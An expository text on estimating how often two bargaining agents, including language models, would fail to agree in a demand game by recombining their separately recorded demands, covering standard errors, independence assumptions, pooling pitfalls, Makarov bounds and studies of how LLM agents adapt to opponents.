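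It also requires that each choice would have been the same in a different pairing. Bergstrom and colleagues justify this for sealed-bid auctions by noting that participants bid once and do not communicate with their group beforehand. In *School Choice* (2006), an experiment on methods of assigning children to schools, Chen and Sönmez also had people play only once, with no practice rounds. This made each person's choice a separate observation, so Chen and Sönmez could run fewer sessions and recombine the choices.

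Their experiment also shows how sampling can go wrong when there are too many combinations to calculate. Each assignment method had two sessions with 36 participants. Taking each of the 36 choices from either session gives 2^36, or about 69 billion, artificial sessions. Chen and Sönmez randomly sampled 14,400 for each method and found that the Gale–Shapley method was significantly more efficient than Top Trading Cycles.

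Calsamiglia, Haeringer and Klijn (2009), in *A Comment On: School Choice*, repeated the random selection many times and found that this result disappeared with enough recombinations. Some other comparisons were just as unstable. In one, 28% of tests based on selections of Chen and Sönmez's size favoured the same method, but only 0.06% did when each selection was 500 times larger.

A forecast for two agents avoids this problem because a computer can check every pair of demands. Even 1,000 demands from each agent make only a million pairs, so sampling pairs at random would just add noise.

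### Forecasting self-play from one list

When the two agents are different, each combination contains one demand from each agent's list. For a self-play forecast, both demands come from the same list, so the experimenter has to decide whether a demand can be paired with itself.

Suppose A's list has only ten demands: two 40s, five 50s and three 60s. If a demand can be paired with itself, 39 of the 100 ordered pairs exceed the pie, so the estimated disagreement rate is 39%. Three of those 39 pairs match a recorded 60 with itself. Excluding all ten self-pairings leaves 36 disagreements in 90 pairs, or 40%.

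Bergstrom and colleagues call the version without self-pairings exact recombination. It is unbiased, so its estimates would average to the true rate over many such lists. Gächter and colleagues made the same adjustment in their matching games. If n of N people gave the same answer, each of them has an (n − 1)/(N − 1) chance of matching another randomly chosen person.

The version with self-pairings corresponds to the bootstrap, whose resamples can include the same item twice. This version's estimate has a bias of (h − D)/n, where n is now the length of the list, h is the share of the agent's demands above 50, and D is its true self-play disagreement rate. For A, h is 30% and D is 39%, so the estimates are on average 0.9 points too low with ten demands and less than 0.1 points too low with a hundred.

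A biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one. Bergstrom and colleagues illustrate this with an auction between two people who each value the item at $1 or $0 with equal probability. The seller earns $1 only if both value it at $1. The same problem arises with an agent that demands 60 half the time and 40 otherwise. Two copies of it disagree only when both demand 60, so the true disagreement rate is 25%.

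With two recorded demands, exact recombination can only give 0% or 100%. The bootstrap gives 25% whenever the two demands differ, which happens to be correct. Its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 40 points, compared with 43 for exact recombination. With four recorded demands, the typical errors are 26.9 and 27.0 points. Estimating the rate from two actual games, which would also use four demands, has a typical error of 30.6 points.

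The bootstrap's advantage is therefore already very small with four demands. Bergstrom and colleagues' paper makes it look larger because an arithmetic error gives the bootstrap's average squared error as 37/1024 instead of 37/512. In their simulations of five-player auctions, the bootstrap is likewise slightly better in small samples and not noticeably different in large ones. For agents that can play hundreds of games, exact recombination is the simpler choice.

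### The standard error

A forecast of 31% from 50 demands per agent is an estimate, and another 50 from each would give a somewhat different figure. The standard error measures how much the forecast typically varies from sample to sample.

Each recorded demand appears in 50 of the 2,500 combinations, so the combinations are not independent. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.9 points, which is far too small. Mullin and Reiley allowed for this overlap by measuring how strongly results vary together when artificial games share a player's choice. The economist Jason Abrevaya showed in 2008 that their estimate tends to be too low. Calsamiglia and colleagues found that the method often produced a negative variance, which is impossible, when they used too few recombinations.

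Abrevaya solved this by recognising recombination as a U-statistic, which applies one fixed calculation to every possible combination of observations and averages the results. Here the calculation returns 1 if two demands add up to more than the pie and 0 if they don't. Statisticians have known since the 1940s how to find the standard error of such averages. The theory also shows that no other unbiased estimate has a smaller variance, unless the forecaster knows more about the shape of the distributions.

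For two agents, the formula is

SE² ≈ V_A/m + V_B/n,

where m and n are the numbers of recorded demands from A and B. V_A measures how much A's chance of disagreement varies with its own demand, and V_B does the same for B.

A's chance of disagreeing with B is 0 when it demands 40, 0.2 when it demands 50 and 0.7 when it demands 60. The average is 0.31, and the variance is

V_A = 0.2 × 0² + 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.7² − 0.31² = 0.0709.

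B's chances of disagreeing with A are 0, 0.3 and 0.8, which gives V_B = 0.0769. With 50 demands from each agent, the standard error is the square root of (0.0709 + 0.0769)/50, or about 5.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 20% to 42%. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 370 demands from each agent.

If A and B played 50 actual games and the experimenter counted the disagreements, the standard error would be the square root of 0.31 × 0.69/50, or 6.5 points. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (2025) decomposes the variance of a closely related statistic in a way that explains the difference. The variance of a single game's result, 0.31 × 0.69 = 0.2139, has three parts: 0.0709 from A's demand, 0.0769 from B's, and 0.0661 from how the two combine. Counting 50 actual games divides all three parts by 50, while recombination divides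 the first two by 50 and the last by 2,500, which makes the last part negligible.

Including that small remainder raises the standard error from 5.4 to 5.5 points. An experimenter would need about 72 actual games to match that precision by counting disagreements, so recombination here is equivalent to having about 43% more data. This gain is near the bottom of Mullin and Reiley's range.

The gain is larger when disagreement requires an unusual demand from both sides. If each agent demands 60 in 10% of games and 40 otherwise, they disagree 1% of the time. Counting disagreements in 50 games gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself. Recombining the demands from those games reduces the standard error to 0.6 points, about the same as counting disagreements in 250 games. But recombination adds nothing if one agent always makes the same demand, because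 the other agent then faces that demand in every pairing.

The formula also shows which agent to test more. Suppose a company owns A and has only 20 recorded demands from B. With 20 from A as well, the standard error is 8.6 points. Recording 1,000 demands from A lowers it to 6.3 points, but no amount of testing A could lower it below 6.2. To improve the forecast much further, the company needs more demands from B.

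Using one agent's list in several forecasts correlates their errors. If A's list contains too many 60s, the forecasts for A against every other agent will tend to be too high. Suppose a third agent, C, has the same distribution as B, and each agent has 50 recorded demands. The errors in the forecasts for A against B and A against C then have a correlation of about 0.48. The forecasts in a table are therefore not independent, which matters when averaging them. The shared errors matter less when comparing B with C, because they partly cancel.

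The standard error accounts only for chance variation in which demands the experimenter recorded. It doesn't account for the effects of a different prompt or counterpart panel, and it assumes that the demands on each list are independent. If A's 50 demands come from five ten-round matches, and their chances of disagreement have a correlation of 0.5 within a match, they are equivalent to only about nine independent demands. If the same holds for B, the standard error is about 13 points instead of 5.4.

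### Using standard statistical software

Most statistical packages can do this calculation because it is almost the same as the Mann–Whitney test, which compares two groups, such as patients on two treatments, by pairing every member of one with every member of the other. *The nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem in small samples* (Nowak, Pauly and Brunner, 2022) defines the quantity the test estimates as the chance that a random value from the second group exceeds one from the first, plus half the chance that they are equal.

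In bargaining, the first group is what A leaves (100 minus each of its demands), and the second is B's demands. The two disagree exactly when B demands more than A leaves. But the software counts half of the ties, where B demands exactly what A leaves, as disagreements. It therefore returns 50% for A and B, the same wrong answer as the bell curve. If all demands are whole tokens, subtracting A's demands from 100.5 instead of 100 fixes this by preventing ties, and the software returns 31%.

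The software must also use the right standard error. The traditional Mann–Whitney test assumes that both groups have the same distribution, which is not justified here. Nowak and colleagues describe several alternatives that work for any two distributions. One of them, by Edgar Brunner and Ullrich Munzel, uses the formula above but divides by m − 1 and n − 1 instead of m and n when estimating V_A and V_B from the recorded demands.

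With short lists, this estimate can be slightly off. *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance* (2024) shows that it can be too high or too low on average, depending partly on ties. The half-token adjustment removes ties, so the estimate can then only be too high on average. For A and B with five demands each, the average estimate corresponds to a standard error of 18.7 points, compared with a true value of 17.9. In simulations of significance tests, Nowak and colleagues got the most reliable error rates from a formula by Maja Pohar Perme and Damjan Manevski that includes the small remainder, but the differences were not large.

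All of these formulas fail when the lists contain no disagreement. Suppose two language models each demand 50 in all 50 of their recorded games. The forecast and its standard error are both 0%, which wrongly suggests certainty, because either model might still occasionally demand more than 50.

This calculation gives a more sensible limit on the disagreement rate. If the true rate is D, one or both of two independent demands must be above 50 in at least that share of games. The chance of seeing no such demand on either list is then at most (1 − D)^50. That bound falls to 5% when D is 5.8%, so the data can't rule out a disagreement rate of up to about 6%. Fifty actual games without a disagreement would give the same limit. To lower the limit below 1%, the experimenter would need about 300 demands from each model.

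## What the independence assumption requires

The 31% forecast for A and B comes from multiplying A's frequencies by B's. More data will make this forecast more precise, but it can still be wrong if an agent changes its demands to suit its opponent, if something links the two agents' demands within a game, or if the experimenter mixed records from different situations.

### Adaptation, coordination and pooling

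A's solo distribution is an average over the counterpart panel, and A may treat B differently from the rest. Suppose A demands 50 in 60% of games against B and 60 in the other 40%, while B's demands stay the same. The disagreement rate is then 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 40%, where 0.2 and 0.7 are the probabilities that B's demand is incompatible with 50 and with 60. Multiplying the two agents' frequencies is still correct here, but A's frequencies need to come from games against B or against opponents that A treats the same way.

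Adding B to the panel doesn't solve this if the experimenter averages over the whole panel. If B is one of five equally weighted opponents, and A demands 40 in 25% of its games against the other four, 50 in 47.5% and 60 in 27.5%, A's averages over the panel could still be 20%, 50% and 30%.

Coordination is a different problem, because it can make the forecast wrong even when both solo distributions are correct. Suppose A and B exchange messages before each game and settle who will get more. Each still demands 40, 50 and 60 as often as before, but B now demands 40 whenever A demands 60, 60 whenever A demands 40, and 50 whenever A demands 50. Every total is 100, so they never disagree, and the forecast is 31 points too high. Agents can also coordinate by learning to take turns over earlier rounds, or by using a cue that both of them see, such as which agent the instructions name first.

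Pooling demands can mislead even when neither agent responds to the other. For example, if each agent's demand depends on its role, a list that mixes the roles doesn't show which demands could have been paired.

Recorded games between A and B can separate adaptation from coordination. Suppose the two disagree in 46% of a long series of games in one fixed situation, and recombining their demands across those games gives a disagreement rate of 40%. The 9-point rise from the predicted 31% to 40% comes from changes in how often each agent makes each demand, and the other 6 points come from which demands occur together.

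### One-shot games without information about the opponent

Adaptation and coordination are both impossible if each agent makes one demand, learns nothing about its opponent and remembers no earlier games. Suppose also that each agent's instructions are the same in every game. A cannot treat B differently from any other opponent, because nothing A sees depends on which opponent it is facing. A's demands can still vary from game to game, but only because of randomness in how it chooses. The same is true of B, and neither agent can observe the other's random choice. Their demands are therefore independent, and the formula gives the correct disagreement rate, apart from sampling error.

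The agents may still have beliefs about opponents in general. If A demands 50 because it expects most opponents to demand 50, it will demand 50 against everyone.

The two agents' randomness must be separate. Two copies of a language model running with the same random seed may make the same demand as each other in every game. Two copies of A would then disagree only when both demanded 60, which happens in 30% of games, compared with the self-play forecast of 39%.

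Bergstrom and colleagues rely on the same reasoning when they recombine auction bids, but they do not test it. Their design also avoids pooling, because the experimenter draws each bidder's valuation independently. If each group instead bid for a different oil field, with its own geological survey, recombination would pair bids for a rich field with bids for a poor one.

Statisticians have good reason to be wary of assuming independence. Côté and Wang (2026), in *Probability of worthwhile effect of monotone-response treatments*, consider medical data in which researchers measure treated and untreated patients separately. In their example, four untreated patients have responses of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four treated patients have 2, 3, 4 and 5. The treatment may have added 1 to every patient's response, or it may have added 4 to one patient's response and nothing to the others'. The average effect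 is 1 either way, but if an increase of more than 2 is dangerous, the treatment harms nobody in the first case and a quarter of patients in the second.

Côté and Wang note that researchers often fill this gap by assuming that the treated and untreated responses are independent, and that other statisticians have heavily criticised this practice. The criticism is persuasive in medicine because both responses belong to the same patient, whose general health is likely to affect both. In a one-shot game, the demands come from separate agents who have no information about each other, and the experimenter has removed the links between them. If the agents can chat or see a shared history, their demands may be linked, so independence is again only an assumption.

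### Mixing situations

Suppose A is the seller in half of its games with B and the buyer in the other half. The seller always demands 60 and the buyer always demands 40, so the two never disagree. But an experimenter who pools the records will find that each agent demands 60 in half of the games and 40 in the rest, and will forecast disagreement in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of games.

Now suppose that in half of the games both agents are instructed to bargain hard, and each demands 60. In the other half, both are instructed to be accommodating, and each demands 40. They disagree in 50% of games. The pooled distributions are the same as before, so the forecast is again 25%.

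These errors arise because the formula pairs every demand on one agent's list with every demand on the other's, including demands made in different situations. With two equally common situations, half of the pairings could never happen, and with ten equally common situations, nine in ten could never happen.

The remedy is to make a separate forecast for each situation and then average the forecasts:

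D = w_1 D_1 + w_2 D_2 + … + w_n D_n,

where D_s is the forecast for situation s and w_s is how often the two agents will meet in it. For the buyer and seller this gives 0%, and for the two sets of instructions it gives the average of 100% and 0%, or 50%. The weights should reflect the games the agents will actually play, even if the experimenter tested some situations more than others.

Forecasting each situation separately and then averaging the forecasts loses little precision. Suppose the experimenter has 1,000 demands from each agent, divided equally among 20 situations, and the agents behave in every situation as A and B do in the running example. Each separate forecast has a standard error of 5.4 points, but the standard error of their average is about 1.2 points, the same as for a forecast from the pooled lists. The practical difficulty is getting records of both agents in every situation.

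The danger of mixed records is well known in statistics. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* describes a hospital with 100 male and 100 female patients. The death rate is 30% for men and 60% for women, and doctors give a new treatment to 80% of the men and 40% of the women. If the treatment has no effect on either sex, 40% of the treated patients die, compared with 52.5% of the untreated. The treatment looks useful only because a larger share of the treated patients are men.

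Yule also shows that mixing different sets of records can create a false association in either direction, or none at all. In the demand game, mixing creates no association if there are four equally common situations, one for each combination of demands of 40 and 60. The agents then disagree in 25% of games, and the pooled forecast is correct. A pooled forecast that matches the observed rate is therefore weak evidence that pooling was harmless, since a different mix of situations could make the forecast wrong.

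Separate forecasts work if the agents' demands are conditionally independent, which means independent once the situation is fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* describes a similar idea, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach formalised. Suppose two simultaneous events happen together more often than they would by chance. According to Reichenbach, they have an earlier common cause C, for which

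P(both events | C) = P(first event | C) × P(second event | C),

and the same equation holds when C is absent. C is then said to "screen off" the correlation. In the example with two sets of instructions, both agents demand 60 in 50% of games, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Once the instructions are fixed, no correlation remains.

The experimenter has to define the situations by something settled before the agents choose, because sorting games by their results can create a link between the agents' demands that wasn't there. Suppose two agents independently demand 40 or 60 with equal probability. They disagree only when both demand 60, which happens in 25% of games. If the experimenter sorts the games by total demand, every game with a total of 100 has one demand of 60 and one of 40. Each agent still demands 60 in half of those games, so the forecast for the group is 25%, although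 none of its games ended in disagreement. Averaged over all games, the forecast is 37.5%, compared with the actual rate of 25%.

### The true merits of a lawsuit

*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) models which disputes go to trial and which settle, and its model has the same structure as the pooling problem. Each dispute has a true merit y, and the plaintiff wins at trial if y is above a legal standard y*. Neither side observes y. The plaintiff's estimate is y + ε_p and the defendant's is y + ε_d, where the errors are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. The estimates are correlated across disputes because both include y, but they are independent once y is fixed.

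Each side uses its estimate to work out the probability that the plaintiff will win. Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, give the condition for a trial as

P_p − P_d > (C − S)/J,

where P_p is the plaintiff's probability, P_d is the defendant's, C and S are the two sides' combined costs of a trial and of settling, and J is the damages. When the plaintiff is this much more optimistic than the defendant, the least the plaintiff will accept is more than the most the defendant will pay. This resembles two demands that exceed the pie.

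*Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Klerman, Lee and Liu, 2018) illustrates the model with a traffic accident. The speed limit is 30 miles per hour, and each side's estimate of the driver's speed is usually within 5 miles per hour of the truth. If the driver was doing 50, both sides expect the plaintiff to win and they will probably settle. If the driver was doing 30, the plaintiff may think it was 35 and the defendant 25, so a trial is much more likely.

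Suppose half of all drivers in such disputes were driving at 50 and the other half at 10. Almost every dispute would settle. But a forecaster who pooled the estimates would forecast trials in about 25% of disputes, because that share of the pairs would match a plaintiff's estimate near 50 with a defendant's estimate near 10.

The independence calculation works for disputes of equal merit. Priest and Klein's simulations set (C − S)/J to one third, so a dispute goes to trial when the plaintiff's estimate of the probability that the plaintiff will win exceeds the defendant's by more than a third. When a case lies exactly on the legal standard, each side's estimate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The gap is then large enough for trial in (2/3)²/2 = 2/9 of disputes, or about 22%. These trials result only from the two sides' separate errors.

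Gelbach (2016) shows that very different litigation models can share a common form, which includes a joint distribution of the two sides' beliefs and a rule for when they litigate. In the demand game, a forecaster knows the rule, but testing each agent alone gives only the separate distributions of their demands, not the joint distribution. Most litigation models with private information on both sides assume that the two sides' information is independent. Klerman and colleagues consider this unrealistic because the two sides usually have much of the same evidence.

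In Priest and Klein's model, the two sides don't communicate, and critics have objected that talking would change the sides' estimates. The economist Robert Aumann proved that two people who start with the same beliefs and come to know each other's updated estimates cannot continue to disagree. Every case would then settle. Lee and Klerman reply that it is unclear whether any procedure could get both sides to reveal their estimates honestly. So in the demand game, allowing messages makes the independence forecast less reliable, and the forecast could be too high or too low.

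The model's most famous prediction, that plaintiffs tend to win about half of trials, has had only modest empirical support. In *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, a 2025 review, Klerman and Lee conclude that the evidence largely confirms the more basic claim that cases that go to trial are not a random sample of disputes. Failed negotiations are not a random sample of negotiations either. In the running example, A demands 60 in 30% of all games but in 68% of those that end in disagreement. A company that kept records only of failed negotiations would greatly overestimate how much A usually demands.

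### What the solo distributions alone imply

A forecaster who knows both solo distributions but not how the demands are linked can still put limits on the disagreement rate. These limits follow from the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which *Value at risk and the diversification dogma* (2016) credits to Wassily Hoeffding in 1940 and Maurice Fréchet in 1951. If one event has probability p and another has probability q, the probability that both happen is at least p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and q. A demands 60 in 30% of games and B in 20%, so both demand 60 in between 0% and 20% of games, compared with 6% under independence.

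The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov asked what the separate distributions of two quantities imply about their sum. As Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, recount, G. D. Makarov and Ludger Rüschendorf independently found the answer in 1982. For the demand game, take any number x and calculate

T(x) = P(A demands more than x) + P(B demands more than 100 − x).

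T(x) is the probability that A demands more than x plus the probability that B demands more than 100 − x. The two demands can total more than 100 only if at least one of these happens, so the disagreement rate is at most T(x). If both happen, the agents are certain to disagree, and by the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds both must happen at least T(x) − 1 of the time. Since this holds for every x, the disagreement rate is at most the smallest value of T(x) and at least the largest value minus 1, limits known as the Makarov bounds.

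In the running example, the smallest value of T(x) is T(50) = 30% + 20% = 50%, and the largest is 100%, for example at x = 45. The disagreement rate must therefore be between 0% and 50%.

Both limits are possible. The disagreement rate is 0% if the agents coordinate so that every total is exactly 100. It is 50% if each agent's 60s always meet the other's 50s and the remaining games combine a 40 with a 50. Half of the totals are then 110 and the other half 90, and each 60 causes disagreement in a different game.

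Zhang and Richardson prove that both limits can always be reached if at least one of the two quantities takes only separate values, such as whole tokens. With smooth distributions, the upper limit on disagreement may not be reachable. Suppose each agent's demands are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The upper limit is then 100%, but the two demands total 100 on average, so their total can't be above 100 in every game. The disagreement rate can therefore get close to 100% but can't reach it.

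The limits also depend heavily on how the rules treat demands that total exactly 100. If the rules required the total to be below 100, the limits for A and B would be 50% and 100%.

A range of 0% to 50% is too wide to be very useful, but the range is narrower for agents that rarely demand more than 50. If two agents each demand more than 50 in 5% of games, they can disagree in at most 10% of games, whatever messages or cues they share, and if neither ever demands more than 50, they can never disagree.

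The bounds hold however the two agents coordinate their demands, but they take each agent's demand frequencies as given, so they may not hold if an agent adapts to its opponent. If A demands 50 in 60% of its games against B and 60 in the other 40%, the limits become 20% and 60%.

Recording more demands of the same kind won't narrow the range, but knowing more about each game can. *Treatment Effects on Ordinal Outcomes* (2015) recommends calculating bounds within each group of patients and averaging them. *Predicting the Distribution of Treatment Effects* (2024) finds that bounds using such information are never wider than bounds that ignore it. In the example where A and B take turns as buyer and seller, the pooled distributions allow any disagreement rate from 0% to 50%. Once the experimenter separates the games by role, each demand is certain and both limits are 0%. In the example with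 two sets of instructions, separating the games by instructions makes both limits 50%.

Knowing how the two demands compare can also help. Côté and Wang discuss earlier work that found the limits for the sum of two quantities when one is never smaller than the other. Suppose messages always establish that A may claim at least as much as B. In the running example, B must then demand 40 whenever A does, and A must demand 60 whenever B does. The disagreement rate can only be between 20% and 30%, which excludes the independence forecast of 31%.

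The limits are much harder to find when three or more agents share one pie. *The upper copula capacity* (2026) describes calculating the worst case as a difficult problem that risk management researchers are still studying.

### How correlation changes the disagreement rate

Agents may disagree less if one tends to ask for less when the other asks for more, but this depends on how much they demand on average.

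Suppose each agent's demands have a standard deviation of 7, as A's and B's do, and the two demands jointly follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ. The standard deviation of their total is

√(7² + 7² + 2ρ × 7 × 7).

The standard deviation of the total demand is 9.9 when the two demands are independent, 7 when their correlation ρ is −0.5, and 12.1 when ρ is 0.5. The table gives the resulting disagreement rates for three average totals.

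| Correlation | Average total 95 | Average total 100 | Average total 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 24% | 50% | 76% |
| 0 | 31% | 50% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 50% | 66% |

Negative correlation keeps the total closer to its average. If the average is below 100, this prevents some disagreements. If the average is above 100, it prevents some deals by making unusually low totals rarer. With a correlation of −1, the total never varies, so the agents always agree when the average total is 95 and never agree when it is 105.

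The same thing can happen when demands are not normally distributed. Suppose two agents each demand 70 in half of their games and 40 in the other half. If their demands are independent, they reach a deal only in the 25% of games where both demand 40. If they take turns, so that one always demands 70 when the other demands 40, every total is 110 and they never reach a deal. Taking turns helps only when the agents' combined demands are low enough for a deal.

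A and B's demands total exactly 100 on average, but they behave more like the pair in the first column because their demands often total exactly 100, which the rules count as a deal. The best cutoff on the curve is again 105, 5 tokens above that total.

Normal curves can still be a poor guide to the worst case. Under perfect positive dependence, both agents make their highest demands together and their lowest demands together. This gives A and B a disagreement rate of 30%, slightly below the independence forecast, even though disagreement rises with the correlation in the first column of the table. *Weak comonotonicity* (2018) notes that perfect positive dependence does not, in general, maximise the chance that a sum exceeds a threshold. It puts two high demands in the same game, where one would have been enough to prevent a deal, so fewer games contain a high demand.

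The pairing that produces the maximum disagreement rate of 50% has a correlation of only 0.02 between A's and B's demands. An experimenter who measured only this correlation would find almost nothing, even though the agents disagree in 50% of their games instead of 31%. To detect this kind of link, the experimenter has to compare the disagreement rate in actual games with the rate from recombining the same demands.

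## How demands change with the counterpart

The independence forecast of disagreement can be wrong when an agent adapts its demands to its opponent. An agent yields if it claims less from a tougher opponent. This leaves room for the opponent's high demand and prevents some disagreements, so the forecast can be too high. An agent matches if it claims more from a tougher opponent, and the forecast can then be too low because two high demands meet in the same game and cause more disagreements.

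### Yielding and matching

Suppose A demands 40 tokens in 20% of its games, 50 in 50% and 60 in 30%. It then meets a tough opponent that demands 50 half the time and 60 the other half. The independence forecast is a disagreement rate of 55%. If A yields by lowering each of its demands by 10 tokens, the rate falls to 15%. If A matches the opponent's toughness by raising each demand by 10 tokens, the rate rises to 90%.

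More generally, let k be the change in A's average demand for each extra token that its opponent demands on average. When A meets an opponent that demands t tokens more than the counterpart panel did, the average total rises by

(1 + k)t.

The independence forecast assumes that k is zero. If k is −1, A lowers its demand by as much as the opponent raises its own, so the average total stays the same. Against an opponent that demands 10 tokens more than the panel, the average total rises by 5 tokens if k is −0.5 and by 15 if k is 0.5.

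In a single game, it makes sense to yield to a tough opponent. If the opponent is certain to demand 60, A earns 40 tokens by demanding 40 and nothing by demanding more. Over several rounds, A might do better by insisting on 50 until the opponent lowers its demand to 50. Yielding for ten rounds earns 400 tokens. Insisting on 50 earns 450 if the opponent gives in after one failed round, 400 if it takes two, and 350 if it takes three. So A has reason to insist only if it expects the opponent to give in very quickly, or if it also cares about its reputation in later games.

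Yielding can fail when both agents do it at the same time. The best reply to a demand of 60 is 40, and the best reply to a demand of 40 is 60. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* uses this property to explain why a demand in such a game can't reveal how many steps ahead a player has reasoned. The same property means that two agents that each reply to the other's last demand can keep switching between 60 and 40. If both start at 60, both drop to 40 and then both return to 60. They disagree in the rounds when both demand 60 and leave 20 tokens unclaimed when both demand 40.

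*Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) summarises a psychological theory that people tend to respond to dominance with submissiveness and to warmth with warmth. The theory predicts that people will yield to a dominant counterpart, but the paper also cites an experiment in which expressing anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives to a deal. In the demand game, players who reach no deal always get zero, so the pressure to yield should be strong.

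### The opponent's identity

An agent that knows who or what its opponent is can adjust its demands before the opponent acts. The cleanest way to measure this is to change only the opponent's label. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) did this in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, with 2,234 people in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had up to two minutes to divide 12 points, and a split became final once at least two players had agreed on it for ten seconds. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but all the players were human, and they did not know their own labels.

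Players who faced one human-labelled and one AI-labelled opponent offered the AI-labelled one less in their opening proposals. Players labelled human offered 3.33 points to the human-labelled opponent and 2.39 to the AI-labelled one. Players labelled AI offered 3.23 and 2.58, respectively. Across all mixed groups, the estimated difference was 0.73 points, or 6% of the pie.

A player who offers one opponent less isn't necessarily demanding more, because the points can go to the other opponent. Players whose two opponents had the same label give better evidence about demands. They offered each opponent about 0.49 points less when both were labelled AI than when both were labelled human, so they claimed about one point more for themselves, or 8% of the pie. This comparison is between different groups of players, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison within a group.

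A difference of 8% could easily decide whether a demand game ends in a deal. Someone who claims 45 tokens from a person and 53 from an AI will reach a deal with a person who demands 50, but not with an AI that demands the same.

Experience did little to change the opening offers, and the gap stayed about the same throughout the ten rounds even though players could see how their opponents bargained. Telling players that the AI represented a human didn't clearly help. AI-labelled players earned £0.16 less per round than human-labelled ones when the instructions described the AI as autonomous, and £0.15 less when they described it as a delegate.

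The label mattered less in two-player agreements, where people kept 5.37 points with an AI-labelled partner and 5.26 with a human-labelled one, a difference small enough to be chance. In three-player agreements, AI-labelled players still earned less. Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71% of the overall earnings gap to worse terms and the rest to exclusion from deals. In earlier experiments with the same bargaining structure, women earned less than men mainly because the other players left them out of deals. A two-player demand game has no third player to turn to, so a higher claim against an AI would lead to disagreement unless the AI claimed less.

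In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people play a three-stage alternating-offers game against either another person or an agent based on a GPT model. A GPT agent may bargain differently from a person, so people could change their offers in response to its behaviour as well as its identity. In one condition, the AI's earnings may affect another participant, which helps to separate people's attitude to the machine from their concern for whoever benefits.

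The most studied identity cue for AI models is that the opponent is a copy of the model. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* tells 13 models this in one-shot games. Two are hosted models from 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and the other 11 are small open-weight models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The paper scores each pair from −1 for the worst joint outcome to +1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium.

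Chicken is the game closest to a demand game. Each player wants to hold firm, but the worst outcome occurs if both do. Most of the open-weight models scored close to zero in it, while the two hosted models did well. In games that require the players to choose different actions, several of the open-weight models scored below −0.5 because both copies tended to make the same choice. In all of these games, the models chose from a table of payoffs rather than making demands.

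The study did not test the same models when they were told they were facing a different agent, so a bad score may reflect the difficulty of the game rather than the identity cue. But the cue is likely to affect demands, because a model told that it is facing a copy can reason that any argument for demanding 60 will occur to the copy too, and that both would then get nothing. If it therefore demands 50 from copies and 60 from other agents, it will never disagree in self-play but will disagree with every other agent that demands more than 40.

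### The opponent's past demands

An agent can also estimate how tough an opponent is from its past demands, and a single observation may change which demand is best. Suppose half of all opponents are tough and demand 60 in 90% of games and 50 in the rest, while the other half do the reverse. If A has seen its opponent demand 50 once, the opponent has an 82% chance of demanding 50 again. Demanding 50 then earns A 41 tokens on average, slightly more than the 40 it is sure to get by demanding 40. If A has instead seen the opponent demand 60 once, demanding 50 earns only 9 tokens on average, so A should demand 40.

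Language models seem much better at using a description of an opponent than a record of its past demands. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms* tested four 2026 models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In its version of the demand game, the pie is 20, and when two demands are incompatible, the player with the lower demand still receives it. When given a description of how deeply the opponent reasoned, the models made the correct demand in 49% to 88% of trials. When they could instead look up 30 of the opponent's past demands, they did so in at most 2.5% of trials.

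These scores probably exaggerate how badly the models used the records. The study deliberately made past demands partly random, even in the least noisy version, which produced the 2.5%. By its formula, an opponent whose most common demand is 15 makes that demand only about 49% of the time and otherwise usually asks for a little less. The scoring accepts only a demand of 14, the best reply to an opponent who always demands 15. Against this opponent, a demand of 14 earns about 5.5 on average and a demand of 12 about 8.4, so a model that replied sensibly to the record would have failed the test.

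The results are also weak evidence about yielding, because this payment rule rewards undercutting. The best reply to a demand of 15 is 14 under this rule, but 5 in the ordinary game with the same pie.

### Reactions over several rounds

When agents play each other repeatedly, each demand can respond to the previous result. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (2024) models a player that has asked for no more than half of the pie. If the round failed, the player keeps its next demand close to the last one, because the opponent must have asked for too much. If the round succeeded, the player raises its demand proportionally and expects the opponent to do the same, so that the two demands add up to the whole pie. For example, two agents that had demanded 40 and 45 out of 100 could next demand 47 and 53.

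Raising demands after a successful round only works if both agents raise them by the right amount. In Phi-3-medium's divide-a-dollar match, both models asked for more after a successful round, and the next round failed. Success can therefore cause the next disagreement, which the independence forecast cannot predict because it ignores the order of the demands.

The largest change in behaviour between self-play and cross-play comes from a different game, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had each pair of models play 50 rounds. The models were Llama-3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (32 and 72 billion),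 all from 2024.

When the models answered without reasoning first, the three larger ones cooperated in every round, both with copies of themselves and with each other. The 8B model defected in almost every round of self-play. When a larger model played the 8B model, both defected in nearly every round. The results imply that the larger model cooperated, on average, in at most about three of the 50 rounds. Someone who knew only the self-play results would have wrongly predicted that the larger models would keep cooperating and that the 8B model would exploit them.

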